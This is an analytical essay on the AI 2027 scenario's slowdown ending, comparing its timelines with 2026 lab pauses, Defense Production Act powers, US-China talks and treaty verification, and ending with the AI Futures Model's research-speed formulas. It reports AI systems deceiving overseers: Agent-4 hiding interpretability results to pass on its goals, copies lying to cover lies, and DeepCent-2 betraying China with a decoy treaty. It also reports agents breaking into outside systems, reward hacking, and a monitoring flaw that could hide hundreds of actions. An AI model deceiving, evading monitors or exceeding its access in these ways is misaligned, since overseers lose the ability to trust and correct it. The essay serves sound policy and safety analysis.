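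The argument is strong if takeoff lasts one year. Legislators would mostly have to rely on existing laws, and voters would have no chance to replace the President. A judge could still issue an emergency order, but only if someone who knew what was happening brought a case.

Three years would be enough to pass a law and see its first effects. It would also include a presidential election, in which candidates could disagree about what to do. Major court cases might still take longer. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not rule that the company had broken the law until August 2024.

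Over ten years, legislatures could pass rules, see how companies responded and amend them, and courts could settle disputes about what the rules meant. The AI Futures Project now wants something close to this. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its 2026 proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040, force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe the extra time as a cautious decade for solving alignment, distributing the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible.

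The decade in that proposal, however, comes from a deal between the United States and China, not from slow AI research. If takeoff would otherwise last a year, governments have to make such a deal before it starts or in its first few months, while only a small group knows how capable the best systems are.

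## What the slowdown ending has the lab and the government do

In the slowdown ending, a small group tries to use the few months it has. After the Oversight Committee's vote in October 2027, OpenBrain gives up Agent-4, loses its lead over China, and regains it by using its American rivals' computing power. It reaches superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. The United States and China agree on a treaty that July, when both already have superintelligent AIs.

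April 2028 is also the takeoff forecast's median date for superintelligence. The slowdown is therefore slower than the race ending, but no slower than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected for a takeoff starting in March 2027.

The forecasts behind AI 2027 set most of the deadlines in this ending. The coder forecast sets the starting date, and the takeoff forecast sets the time between later milestones. The compute and security forecasts determine how close behind China is. None of the five supplements covers how long it takes to align an AI or negotiate a treaty, so those durations are looser guesses.

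### October 2027: the vote and the end of Agent-4

The safety team has already asked OpenBrain's leaders to stop using Agent-4, return to Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent system. The leaders hesitate. The leaked memo then causes a public backlash, foreign governments demand a pause, and the committee narrowly votes to slow down. The takeoff forecast puts this decision in the autumn, soon after AI overtakes human researchers. The compute and security forecasts explain why the committee has a lead of only two months.

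Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the memory that half a million copies share, so they have to message one another in English. Many copies invent new lies to protect old ones. Weaker models read all the messages, and the alignment team uses the lies found there to train a lie detector.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. According to the PDF edition of the AI Futures Project's scenario, only about ten people on its secret project had at least a year's experience working on aligning superhuman AI. The newcomers increase the company's alignment expertise fivefold and make groupthink less likely.

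The enlarged team takes frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolates them, and asks each the same questions about its research. They all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they contradict one another when the researchers press for details. The team discovers that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a neural network. It was hiding the results so that it could use them to pass its own goals on to its successor.

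In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain investigates Agent-4, then shuts it down and restarts older models. The takeoff forecast leaves little time for the investigation, because in the race ending Agent-4 completes its successor in November.

The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English. OpenBrain starts from Agent-2's early training and removes the model's ability to reason in vectors, which humans can't read. It also adds programs that paraphrase the model's thoughts, so the model has a harder time hiding messages in them. Safer-1 is still misaligned because most of its training resembles Agent-4's, but people can catch it plotting by reading its reasoning.

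According to the AI Futures Project's footnotes, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because research is moving too fast for people to keep up on their own. The deadline therefore pushes the company to rely on the system it has most reason to distrust.

### The lead as a budget of months

OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent determines how much progress it can give up before DeepCent catches up. With a two-month lead, it can give up about two months of progress.

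Switching to Safer-1 uses up OpenBrain's entire lead over DeepCent. Agent-4 could speed up algorithmic research 70-fold by October, but Safer-1 speeds it up only 20-fold. OpenBrain's research speedup had been 25-fold in August, so the switch puts the company roughly back where it was two months earlier, about level with DeepCent in October. By December, the two companies have AIs of similar ability. In the race ending, OpenBrain's lead instead grows to three months by November.

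In November, the President refills the budget using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the executive branch compel private companies to serve national defence needs. He effectively closes the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also mentions the Act as a possible legal basis for a single government-run project.)

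This helps because, in the compute forecast, OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant compute rises from 20% to 50% while DeepCent has 10%. OpenBrain goes from having twice as much compute as DeepCent to having five times as much. Chinese researchers could once make up for having fewer chips with better ideas, but by this point AIs do all the research in both countries, and their progress depends heavily on how many experiments they can run. More compute therefore lets OpenBrain move faster even though its AI is no better than DeepCent's.

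OpenBrain's lead returns slowly. In February 2028, its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. If these multipliers are taken as the companies' relative speeds, OpenBrain does 200 months of human-only research in a month, and DeepCent needs about ten more days to do the same amount. OpenBrain's lead therefore grows by about ten days each month. American cyberattacks, which by then slow China's progress by 40%, could add more.

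Pooling compute also stops the other American companies from catching up while OpenBrain retrains its models. But the government can do this only once. In the scenario, the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute. The 20% still outside OpenBrain after the pooling can't be added because it is too scattered, too insecure or too important for other uses.

The merger has to happen quickly because OpenBrain is already losing its lead. The other companies' leaders make this possible by accepting nominal payments and not suing. In return, they and many of their staff join the enlarged OpenBrain.

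### December 2027 to July 2028

In December China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides have worked on ways to verify an agreement, such as having inspectors check that chips are switched off or putting tamper-resistant devices on chips to report what they are running. But neither government wants to be seen as giving in, and neither trusts these checks to expose cheating, so they reach no agreement. The takeoff forecast puts superintelligence four months away, which leaves little time to try again.

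OpenBrain completes Safer-2 by January, under pressure from DeepCent, which is no longer behind. Hundreds of alignment researchers have spent the previous month repeatedly changing Safer-1's training and reading its reasoning to see which goals and principles it has learned. They find a training method that produces the intended goals instead of just the appearance of them. Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so OpenBrain has taken three months to get back to that level with a safer system.

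Safer-3 follows in February. It uses a more advanced design that humans can't read directly, and OpenBrain relies on Safer-2 to check it. The President asks Safer-3 for advice, and it sets out three options: hold back, race hard, or make a deal with China. He chooses to race, even though Safer-3 thinks more time would reduce the risk of losing control of its successors.

In April OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is superintelligent. The takeoff forecast makes this date possible. Almost half a million AI researchers work at 40 times human speed, and people can no longer follow what they do. AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some staff beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on without a second pause because its recovered lead over DeepCent is still small.

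The AIs negotiate the deal in July. DeepCent-2, China's superintelligence, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and is willing to betray China for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs design Consensus-1, an AI whose first priority is to enforce their treaty, and chips that can run only treaty-compliant AIs. China's leaders receive a decoy version of the agreement, while Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House. Both countries begin replacing their chips, which takes several months.

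The pressure for this treaty comes from a military build-up that could turn into war, not from a deadline set by a forecast. But the treaty does depend on an early takeoff, because the AI Futures Project thinks nobody could build something like Consensus-1 before learning to align superintelligence.

### What has to go right

The slowdown ending first requires someone to catch Agent-4. The AI Futures Project considers it "very plausible" that nobody would, because Agent-4 is already better than people at AI research and the real leading company might put less effort into looking than OpenBrain does. In the story, catching it also takes a whistleblower and a committee willing to act on uncertain evidence. Agent-4 then has to let OpenBrain shut it down, although it has been running the company's cybersecurity. The AI Futures Project thinks an AI in that position would probably not try to escape,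 because it would lose too much if caught, but gives several reasons why this could be wrong.

The alignment work has to succeed within about three months, from October to January. At Safer-1's multiplier of 20, that equals five years of human-only research. The authors think hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do the whole job without AI, so the schedule works only if AI speeds up alignment about as much as it speeds up other AI research. That is doubtful, because people don't fully trust the AIs and still have to read the experiment reports and argue about them, which they can't do 20 times faster.

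Safer-1's English reasoning also has to reveal the model's actual goals. If Safer-1 can hide its plans in ordinary-looking text, the researchers could choose a training method that only makes Safer-2 look aligned. Safer-2 would then check Safer-3, and the mistake could pass from one system to the next.

Finally, DeepCent must not get far enough ahead to win, and China must not attack while it fears losing. The final treaty depends on even more luck. DeepCent hastily adopts an alignment method that fails, and DeepCent-2 cares so little about China that it betrays the country. A Chinese superintelligence loyal to its government might still agree to a treaty, but it would have no reason to help the United States overthrow that government, as DeepCent-2 does around 2030.

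### Why the authors don't recommend it

The AI Futures Project presents the slowdown ending as a forecast, its best guess at how people could muddle through with luck and with good people winning power struggles. The group writes that the ending "does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for," and it considers the ending's assumptions about technical alignment optimistic.

Apart from the vote to slow down, *AI 2027* doesn't specify which of the ending's actions it endorses and which it rejects. These actions include the forced merger of American companies, the use of Agent-4 to train its replacement, and the President's refusal to seek a deal in February. The same team's later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, reverses the order of events. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal years before superintelligence.

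AI 2027 includes the slowdown ending, a path its authors don't recommend, partly because they think many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, are aiming for something like it. The authors wanted those people to describe their own version in similar detail.

### The same steps with a three-year takeoff

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in 13 months. The table shows when each event would happen if it took three times as long to arrive, counting from March 2027. These later dates are arithmetic, not forecasts from AI 2027.

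| Step | Scenario | Three times slower | What the deadline would still force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote and withdrawal of Agent-4 | October 2027 | December 2028 | Withdrawal, but not a decision within weeks |
| Pooling of American compute | November 2027 | March 2029 | Possibly some pooling, but not by emergency order |
| Failed talks with China | December 2027 | June 2029 | Nothing; the talks could continue |
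| Safer-2 | January 2028 | September 2029 | Retraining, with more time for human checks |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2030 | Nothing, if a deal came first |
| Treaty | July 2028 | March 2031 | Nothing; the countries could agree earlier |

OpenBrain would still have to stop using Agent-4, because a misaligned AI that runs a company's security is dangerous however fast AI progresses. But the committee could order more tests before deciding whether to retrain from an older model, and it would have less reason to let Agent-4 help. Outside researchers could join when AI first overtakes human researchers, six months before the vote instead of two.

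If the difference in ability stayed the same, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent would grow from two months to six. OpenBrain would still lose all of that lead by going back to a model as weak as Safer-1, because regaining the lost ability would also take three times as long. But DeepCent would catch up a year before superintelligence instead of four months before.

With that year, the government would have less need for the Defense Production Act. The vote would come 18 months before superintelligence, and the RAISE Act took half that long to go from proposal to signature. Congress could therefore debate a merger of the AI companies, set fair payments and decide who controls the result. But the law would have to take effect sooner after signing than the RAISE Act does. The President could also try voluntary agreements first.

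How much time the alignment team gains depends on why takeoff is slower. If AI speeds up research less, it will probably speed up alignment research less too, and the work that takes three months in the scenario could take nine. If AI speeds up research just as much but superintelligence requires more of it, the alignment work could still take three months. The team would then have far longer to test Safer-2 before anyone built something much more powerful.

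A deal with China would benefit most from a slower takeoff. Replacing the chips takes several months, which is hard to fit between the December talks and superintelligence in April, but a year would be enough. With that much time, neither government would have to leave the negotiations to AIs it couldn't check. The two governments would still have to overcome the distrust that ends the December talks, though they would have longer to do it.

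## Whether those steps can be taken within months

In the slowdown ending, a lab gives up its best AI, the government pools American compute, and the United States and China agree on a treaty, all within nine months. Nobody has tried any of this on such a scale, but smaller versions of all three steps happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own training, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and the American and Chinese presidents started a dialogue on superintelligence.

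### Stopping and restarting AI training

Most of the 2026 pauses followed incidents in which AI agents accessed computer systems without permission. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Tribune reported that OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

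| Company and time | Trigger | What the company stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Flaws in its training environments, including tasks that rewarded cheating | All changes to those environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | The July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
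| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models entered real computer systems during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model that gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

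Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

All of these pauses were partial. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* contrasts what the two companies did with the far broader and longer halt that the campaign group PauseAI wants.

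Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then went through its research workloads one at a time. On 18 August, many of them had yet to move to safer environments.

Noticing a problem can take much longer. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the AI use it monitors.

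Knowing when to restart is also hard. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments and repaired the flaws they found. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AIs, published the results of an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The reviewers had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

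The September pause came closest to OpenBrain's decision, because OpenAI stopped both training its frontier models and using them internally. But it started using them again after 11 days, whereas OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 for good and retrains a replacement from a model two generations older. In February 2026, Anthropic took a similar but much smaller step when it undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. Anthropic could restart from a version it had saved before the model learned to do this.

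Anthropic's work in the spring shows what a company can do in two or three months. In early April it began a company-wide security drive and moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. By early summer most teams had met their targets. During the month-long freeze on training environments, which overlapped with this drive, the company found problems in more than 10% of them.

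Despite all this work, Anthropic had not properly secured its evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran for it. The incidents it disclosed in July happened during evaluations of this kind. In its early findings, the company also blamed the models, which were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task and explained away signs that they were on the real internet. At the end of August, Anthropic was still investigating why the models behaved this way.

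A lab can therefore stop using a model in days and make its systems considerably more secure in a few months. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows that three months is enough to find a training method that reliably gives an AI the intended goals, as OpenBrain does between October and January. A lab hoping to copy OpenBrain would at least need an older model it trusted to take over the work, monitoring of all internal use, written conditions for stopping and restarting, and outside reviewers who already had access.

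A pause also sacrifices more progress as AI speeds up research. At a progress multiplier of 25, an 11-day pause would give up as much algorithmic research as humans alone would do in about nine months. But it would use up less than a fifth of OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent.

Companies may still be unwilling to make that sacrifice. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it weakened the commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after the August pause that labs need only "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that market pressure would help determine how much time labs took.

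Anthropic wants a lawful, verifiable, industry-wide mechanism for pacing development. With one in place, a company could slow down without simply losing its lead to a competitor, but no company can create one alone.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The slowdown ending relies on the Defense Production Act to pool American compute. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has since broadened it to cover natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Grabow writes that it has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy. The extension in force in February 2026 ran until September, and the Trump administration was invoking the Act again in late October.

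The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained the government's main powers to compel companies in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* covers the Defense Production Act's rules for cooperation between rivals.

| Power | What the President can do | How presidents have used it |
|---|---|---|
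| Priority orders | Put the government ahead of a company's other customers | Routinely, in defence procurement |
| Compelled contracts and allocation | Make companies accept contracts, and decide who gets "materials, services, and facilities" | To ration metals in the Korean War and redirect medical supplies during the pandemic |
| Funding | Offer loans and promise to buy goods | For many industries, including fuel in October 2026 |
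| Voluntary agreements | Let competitors cooperate with less risk under antitrust law | For munitions and nuclear energy in Trump's second term |
| Information | Make companies report on their activities | For AI training and safety tests under President Biden |

Allocation is the closest match to what the President does in the slowdown ending. Data centres are facilities in the ordinary sense, and the Act lets the President attach whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. But Rozenshtein notes that presidents have hardly used this power since the Korean War, and courts have had little chance to rule on how far it goes. He also expects judges to be sceptical of an agency that claims sweeping authority from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently refused to accept such wording as grounds for Trump's emergency tariffs.

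The government would probably have the strongest case against cloud companies, which already sell computing time. It could place a priority order with them and give the compute to OpenBrain for work on a government contract. A lab that uses its data centres only for its own research could object that it doesn't sell computing time. The Act's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for that reason, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

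Closing the rivals' AGI projects would be harder to justify. The original 1950 Act gave the President the power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, relying on his general powers as president. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. A judge could block a forced merger of AI companies even sooner, because courts can sometimes issue temporary orders within days.

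In AI 2027, the companies' leaders agree not to sue. If one of them did sue, and the case moved as fast as the steel companies' case did, the Supreme Court could return that company's compute in January, three months before superintelligence arrives in the scenario.

### The threat against Anthropic

The government has already threatened to use the Act against an AI company, though for a different purpose. On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday evening to let the military use Claude without the company's restrictions. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If the company refused, Hegseth would either use the Act or declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

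Some experts told the Associated Press (via The Durango Herald) that using the Act this way would be unprecedented and could lead to lawsuits. The administration apparently dropped the idea by Friday. Lawfare reported that the administration chose the supply-chain designation instead, with a six-month transition during which Anthropic would keep serving the military. Anthropic promised to fight any such designation in court.

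Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that Hegseth could succeed without winning a court case if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. A president who wanted the leading labs to merge could try the same tactic, and the labs' leaders might well give in. But Anthropic did not give in that week, even though the government was asking for much less than a handover of most of its compute.

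### How fast the Act works

A president can invoke the Defense Production Act in a day, but it usually takes months to have an effect. President Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators on 27 March 2020, and the company, which had started preparing before the order, delivered the last of 30,000 about five months later. When Trump invoked the Act in October 2026 to spend $150 million on increasing fuel production, an energy adviser told CBS News that refineries need "months and calendar quarters" to restart units (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act*).

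Even reporting requirements take time to put into effect. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of powerful AI systems to report their safety tests to the government. Three months later, the companies were only about to start reporting (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The government has since rescinded that order. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026, it told the White House voluntarily.

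Pooling compute could be faster than making ventilators, because the data centres already exist. But OpenBrain would have to run its software on its rivals' hardware and protect its models there from spies. Anthropic's security drive took most of its teams two or three months, and they already knew the systems. In the slowdown ending, about that much time passes between the November merger and OpenBrain's renewed lead in February, so the schedule is possible if nobody resists and little goes wrong.

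A voluntary agreement would avoid much of the legal conflict. The Pentagon official Michael Cadenazzi said such agreements let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude", as Roque reported in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (2026). AI companies could use one to share compute, or to slow down together as Anthropic has proposed. The President has to initiate the agreement. The Attorney General must then consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and decide that national defence requires the agreement and that no less restrictive option would work. The government normally has to publish the agreement and hold the meetings in public, though it can close them for security reasons.

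During the pandemic, the government took from late March to mid-August 2020 to put a voluntary agreement on medical supplies into effect. If the White House started the same process at the beginning of November 2027 and took as long, the AI companies' agreement would be ready in late March 2028, the month before superintelligence arrives in the slowdown ending.

A cooperative merger within a few months is therefore plausible, but a forced one would be legally risky. The government could improve its chances by preparing a voluntary agreement and listing the data centres secure enough to use. Congress could also pass a law in advance specifying when the President may pool compute, how much the companies would receive and who would control the result.

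### The White House accord and Trump's position

The most direct US government response to the incidents of 2026 was not legally binding. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

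Governments can conclude this kind of agreement quickly because it forces nobody to do anything. It could still help prepare for a crisis, since auditors who already knew the companies' systems would save weeks of work. But the accord doesn't oblige any company to stop training a dangerous model, and Trump did not want to slow the industry down. The Associated Press reported that he vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that he had said after meeting Xi Jinping that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

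A president with those views might be more willing to merge the AI companies to stay ahead of China than to give up a model like Agent-4.

### Talks with China

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In September they agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The White House also said they would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

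Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments would compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after the Shenzhen meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

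These agreements are useful, especially if an AI incident might look like a deliberate attack. In a fast takeoff, the warning channel could help prevent a misunderstanding that leads to war. But none of the agreements limits what either country may build, so they leave out the hardest part of the treaty in AI 2027.

The two countries were also still in dispute over chips. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI technology for China days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. After three summits in seven months, they had got no further than discussing tests and warnings.

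### How long verification takes

A treaty that limits AI development needs a way to detect cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The researchers think governments could eventually combine these approaches to verify compliance with confidence. But they found that many of the technologies needed more research and nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested them.

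How long this takes depends greatly on what the treaty prohibits. If both countries agreed to switch off their largest data centres for a while, inspectors could visit the sites and check that the chips weren't running. The governments would need to know where the data centres were, but they wouldn't need to learn anything about the AIs. A rule that allowed some training and banned the rest would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing without gaining access to military or commercial secrets.

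The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles gives a rough idea of how long inspections take to organise. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating in 1981, signed in December 1987 and started inspections seven months later, in July 1988. If the talks in AI 2027 had succeeded in December 2027 and inspections had followed after the same interval, they would have started in July 2028, three months after superintelligence. The treaty inspectors also had a simpler task, because missiles are large and easy to count, and their use doesn't change from day to day.

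Special chips would take longer. Engineers normally need years to design a new AI chip and produce it in large numbers. Each government would also want to examine the design for hidden weaknesses before allowing the chips into its data centres. In the slowdown ending, superintelligent AIs design the new chips, but a treaty meant to come before superintelligence can't rely on that help.

The United States and China could therefore set up a warning channel within months. They might manage a short mutual halt in that time if they had already trained inspectors and exchanged lists of data centres. They could not safely wait until a misaligned AI was discovered to start work on chip-based verification. They would have to agree on what counted as a violation and test the devices together years beforehand, perhaps on a few ordinary data centres.

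### Whether a crisis would speed governments up

One objection to these estimates is that they come mostly from ordinary times, and that frightened governments can act within weeks, as Congress did with the Patriot Act.

A more relevant example is what the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which brought them close to nuclear war. The following June they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and it was working ten weeks later. In July, American, Soviet and British negotiators took ten days to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came into force in October, less than a year after the crisis. Fear of a misaligned AI could have a similar effect, particularly if the United States and China both thought it might escape human control.

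But the negotiators of 1963 had much to build on. The three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and each could already detect most of the prohibited tests from outside the others' territory. The crisis led them to accept these existing checks but produced no new ones. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A treaty that also banned underground tests wasn't ready for signature until 1996 and still hasn't come into force.

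The same would probably be true of AI. A frightened government could use an existing law, sign an agreement its lawyers had already written, or send out inspectors who were already trained. It couldn't test a monitoring device much faster, except with the help of the AIs it was worried about.

A crisis may also push governments in the wrong direction. Leaders who realise how powerful AI has become may fear losing to a rival more than they fear the AI, as they do in the race ending. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face incident, the United States and China had agreed on a warning channel, though the incident may not have been the reason. In the same period, Trump rejected calls for new guardrails and the companies resumed most of the training they had stopped.

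The crisis may also come too late. In AI 2027, the memo leaks in October, six months before superintelligence in the slowdown ending and two months before it in the race ending. Earlier incidents leave more time to respond, but they involve less capable AIs, so they do less damage and give governments less reason to hurry.

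## The December 2025 model and its later dates

At the end of December 2025, the AI 2027 team published the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which replaced its two coder forecasts and its takeoff forecast with one simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence (ASI) and beyond. With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date for an automated coder (AC) was late 2030. The superhuman coder (SC), the stronger milestone used in April 2025, arrived around the start of 2032.

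### From research effort to effective compute

The model measures AI's capabilities by effective compute, the amount of training compute a company would need to build an equally capable AI with today's methods. Effective compute grows when a company trains on more chips or improves its software:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

A company that uses ten times as much training compute, with algorithms five times as efficient, has 50 times as much effective compute.

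The forecasters supply the future growth of compute and human staff. The simulation then calculates software efficiency (S) from research effort (R):

percentage growth rate of S = R / S^β

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Lifland's median value is 0.315, so after each doubling of efficiency, the same effort produces about 20% slower growth. If a company permanently doubled its research effort, its software would eventually be about nine times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and the advantage would stop growing.

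Research effort is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the company gets done. Throughput (X) depends on experiment compute (K) and coding labour (L):

X = (α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

Economists use this formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other. The weight α sets how much compute matters compared with coding. Extra coders help, but they eventually run short of chips for their experiments. Coders also get in one another's way, so the model uses roughly the square root of their number, which means four times as many coders count as about twice as much labour. Experiment compute also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65.

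In the model, AI contributes labour by doing coding tasks. The share of these tasks it can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. Human coders move to the remaining tasks, which can still delay the whole project.

The team's 90% range for the speedup from unlimited coding labour was 2 to 201 times. The table uses 20, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, with compute and research taste held fixed. The speeds come from applying the formula directly, not from the team's simulations.

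| Coding labour compared with humans alone | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.1 times |
| 27,000 times | 4.3 times |
| Unlimited | 20 times |

The top row matches the team's estimate for late 2025, when having AI was like having 1.8 times as many software engineers. Lifland also put the resulting speedup of software research at 1.1. For a finished SC, which corresponds to the 27,000-fold row, the new formula gives a speedup close to the multiplier of 5 in the April takeoff forecast. But a hundredfold increase in coding labour only about doubles the speed of research, so AI can do much less to speed up its own development.

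### From time horizons to the automated coder

The simulation also needs to know how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) requires. The team estimates this from METR's time horizons:

1. It calculates how effective compute has grown, and uses this to convert METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute.
2. It extends that trend, usually with each doubling of the horizon requiring less additional effective compute than the one before.
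3. The forecaster chooses the horizon an AC needs, and the trend gives the effective compute at which AI will reach it. The forecaster can also add an allowance for the difference between tests and real work.
4. That amount becomes the point on the S-curve where AI can do every coding task. An estimate of how much AI helps coders today fixes the lower part of the curve.

The model ties growth in time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, so horizons grow more slowly if companies can't get chips as quickly as before.

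An AC using 5% of a company's compute must be as productive as all its human coders working without AI. Lifland's median requirement for this was a horizon of 125 years, up from the 10 years he had required for an SC in April. He estimated that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, compared with 4.5 in the earlier forecast. If that rate stayed constant, going from 10 years to 125 would take another 20 months.

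Kokotajlo chose a shorter horizon because he thought a horizon of 125 years was far longer than AI would need for experiments and research taste to replace coding as the bottleneck. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to an even longer requirement of 200 years. The reader argued that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software does only 10 years of it, so an AI that reliably completes 10-year tasks is already superhuman.

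Like the earlier 10-year requirement, the 125 years allow for things the tests leave out, which makes the number very hard to check.

### Research taste once coding is automated

In the model, research taste becomes the main source of acceleration after AI automates coding. Taste is measured by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment, with the median researcher scoring 1 and someone better than 99.9% of researchers scoring 3.7. Each tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI's taste by a roughly constant number of standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary).

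AI replaces the researchers with the weakest taste first, so it raises the company's average taste slowly at first. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives when AI matches the best human's taste while using 1% of the company's compute. This definition is easier to meet than April's, which also required many copies working much faster than people.

Whether better taste leads to ever faster progress depends on m, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Suppose a company has fully automated its research, gets no more compute and gains nothing further from coding. Each doubling of research speed then takes b times as long as the one before, where:

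b = 2^(β/m − 1)

If m is greater than β, b is below 1, so each doubling is shorter than the last. The team calls this a taste-only singularity. In Lifland's median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The April forecast implied a b of about 0.7.

At Lifland's median value of m, AI needs about 200 times as much effective compute to go from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's. The team estimated this rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. This method is more systematic than asking friends at AI companies, but research taste could improve at a different rate from the skills the team looked at.

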